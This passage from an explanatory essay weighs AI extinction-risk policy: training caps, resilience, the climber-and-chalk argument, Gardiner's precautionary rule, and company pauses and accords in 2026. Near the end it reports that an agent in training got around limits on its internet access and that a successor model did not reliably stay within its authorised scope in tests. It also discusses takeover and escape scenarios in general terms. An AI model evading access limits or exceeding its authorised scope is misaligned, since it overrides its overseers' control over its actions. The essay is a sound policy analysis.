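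People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which few people consider a threat to humanity, because it took about four times the permitted amount of training. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because methods improve each year, so the same amount of training produces a more capable model. Their draft shows how much a ban on a future technology may have to restrict present technology.

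### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the essay that called estimates of existential risk too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend that governments focus on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. They warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure and could make society more fragile.

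Resilience is especially valuable when experts disagree, because much of it is useful whoever turns out to be right. Better computer security, for example, would help against ordinary criminals even if no AI ever escaped human control. Bengio and colleagues, who expect technical safeguards to fail sometimes, also see value in resilience. Their examples include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing institutions for unfamiliar threats.

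But people can recover only from disasters that leave them able to act. Hospitals and backup generators wouldn't help much if an AI had permanently taken control of the country. Some resilience measures do make a takeover less likely, for example by making laboratories or weapons systems harder to break into. So resilience is a good first policy for someone who doubts the catastrophe will happen, but someone who fears it will need other policies as well.

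The two sides are closer than they seem on how unreliable the estimates are. Bengio agrees that polls of experts can't justify a policy by themselves, but he thinks they deserve some weight, as economists' long-term forecasts do. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, which multiplies an infinite loss by a minute probability, because the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a probability of 5%.

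### Benefits, rivals and power

The most direct objection to slowing down is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that these benefits are certain and substantial, while experts don't agree that the danger exists. He would postpone regulation until officials know more. Bengio replies that it would be better to find a cure for cancer a little later than to risk everyone's death.

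An example with invented numbers helps show what they disagree about. Suppose a one-year pause would delay medical advances that could have saved a million lives, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. Counting only those deaths, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. That threshold is small, but nobody has measured how much a year's pause would reduce the risk. The reduction could be large if companies spent the year developing better methods of control, or zero if they only waited and then carried on as before, in which case the million people would have died for no benefit.

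Rivals are one reason a pause might achieve little. A careful laboratory that stops may let a careless one take the lead, and American officials fear that China would take the lead if the United States stopped. As in the earlier example of the company and its competitor, each side can have a reason to hurry even though both would do better by waiting. Bengio, who thinks democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, calls this a tragic dilemma. He answers that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, so each government has an interest in preventing the other from making a fatal mistake. That interest makes an agreement possible, but only between governments that believe in the danger, because a government that considers it remote will be more afraid of losing the race.

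They would also have to be able to check on each other. Bengio admits that this is hard with software, which is easy to copy and hide, and suggests building controls into the most advanced chips. According to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, the AI researcher David Krueger goes further and sees ending the production of advanced AI chips as the surest way to stop the race.

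Such controls raise a different fear, that governments would abuse them. Officials who could inspect every large computing centre and forbid lines of research would have great power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present race creates more. They have a point, since only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, and whichever won might become extraordinarily powerful. Bengio would require these companies to include independent scientists and representatives of the public on their boards.

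Neither side has shown which danger is greater, but the comparison depends on the policy. A law that requires companies to report incidents gives officials very little power to abuse, while a worldwide system for inspecting chips gives them much more and so needs a correspondingly stronger case.

### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne examine an argument that some precautions make the eventual disaster worse. Suppose a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while one from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

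The same reasoning applies to AI if a serious failure is certain to happen eventually, failures are worse when the system is more powerful, and safety measures delay the first failure until the system has become more powerful. In that case, the measures do more harm than good.

Some arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose an AI without safety measures is sure to cause a disaster. With them, there is a probability *q* that no disaster ever happens, but if one does, it is *k* times as bad. The measures reduce the expected damage only if

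*q* > 1 − 1/*k*

If the later disaster would be twice as bad, the measures must have a better than 50% chance of preventing it. If it would be 100 times as bad, the chance must be better than 99%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become that reliable, because fallible people have to design and operate them. Preventing every disaster also takes far more precision than causing one. Even if AI helps people improve their defences, a disaster could happen during a brief period when the dangers outpace them.

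Opponents can also argue for preparing to limit the damage, as a net below the cliff would, although Cappelen and colleagues think a net has the same reliability problems. Or they can object that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. They should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town and will kill more people than an attack on the village would have. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is far less clear with AI that an early failure would leave the later ones unchanged.

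Their argument is a useful warning about measures that reassure people enough to let development continue. It is much weaker against measures that stop development, because limiting training also limits how much harm a later failure could do. They acknowledge that their argument might support a ban on certain research or restrictions on hardware. It would also be reckless to withhold safeguards in the hope of a small, instructive accident, because they define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and nobody could be sure that the survivors would respond by stopping development.

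### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Gardiner would base a decision on the worst possible outcome only when four conditions hold. The first is that nobody has reliable probabilities. AI risk clearly meets this condition, since estimates run from almost zero to 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize these estimates to argue against restrictions, but their criticism therefore helps the case for applying Gardiner's rule.

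The decision-makers must also care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees. Whether they do depends largely on what they would be giving up. If a treaty let people keep today's AI and delayed superintelligence by ten years, a healthy person in a rich country might not mind much, but someone with an incurable disease might mind a great deal. If the prohibition turned out to be permanent, even the healthy person would be giving up far more.

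Next, the options the rule rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. Extinction is unacceptable, but it counts against building superintelligence only if the cautious option avoids it. A laboratory that stops alone does not avoid it, because a rival may still cause it. Extinction is then the worst case whether the laboratory stops or not, so comparing only worst cases can't settle its choice. The same is true of a single government. An enforceable international agreement might avoid extinction, but someone who thought it could lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship would think the agreement had an unacceptable outcome too.

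Finally, the feared outcome must be plausible. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, found that AI systems at the time couldn't permanently escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 adds a real incident, and together this evidence seems enough to pass Resnik's plausibility test. LeCun would disagree, but he would have to show that the danger is fanciful, not just unlikely.

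On this assessment, Gardiner's rule gives some support to an enforceable international limit on the most powerful systems, for people who can tolerate the delay and trust the inspectors. It doesn't support a ban on ordinary AI, because the danger is smaller and the benefits lost would be more certain. It also can't justify one laboratory stopping alone, although the laboratory may have other reasons to stop, such as the harm its own system could do.

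### What companies and governments did in 2026

By the end of 2025, several companies had promised to stop development under certain conditions. Bengio and colleagues list 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year. Meta's, for example, required it to stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk. But these promises were voluntary, there was no standard system of outside audits, and a study of earlier promises found that companies had kept them unevenly.

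Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new position is reasonable if stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but if every company reasons this way, none will stop.

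OpenAI has paused several times. After the attack on Hugging Face, it suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its framework had required a halt at that level until safeguards met a set standard. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. Later that month an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause. It also shelved the release of a successor that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

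These pauses show that laboratories always had options besides building and banning. In terms of the climber argument, the July attack was a fairly small fall that led OpenAI to stop briefly and then continue with more safeguards. Whether those safeguards are a net or only more chalk depends on how they perform with stronger models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This fits Anthropic's decision in February, because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry to act, as it would have to for a slowdown.

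The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that President Donald Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety.

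The accord adopts some of the milder measures and leaves the pace of development to the companies. If a company later finds that it should stop, it will face the same competitors as before, with no assurance that they will stop too.
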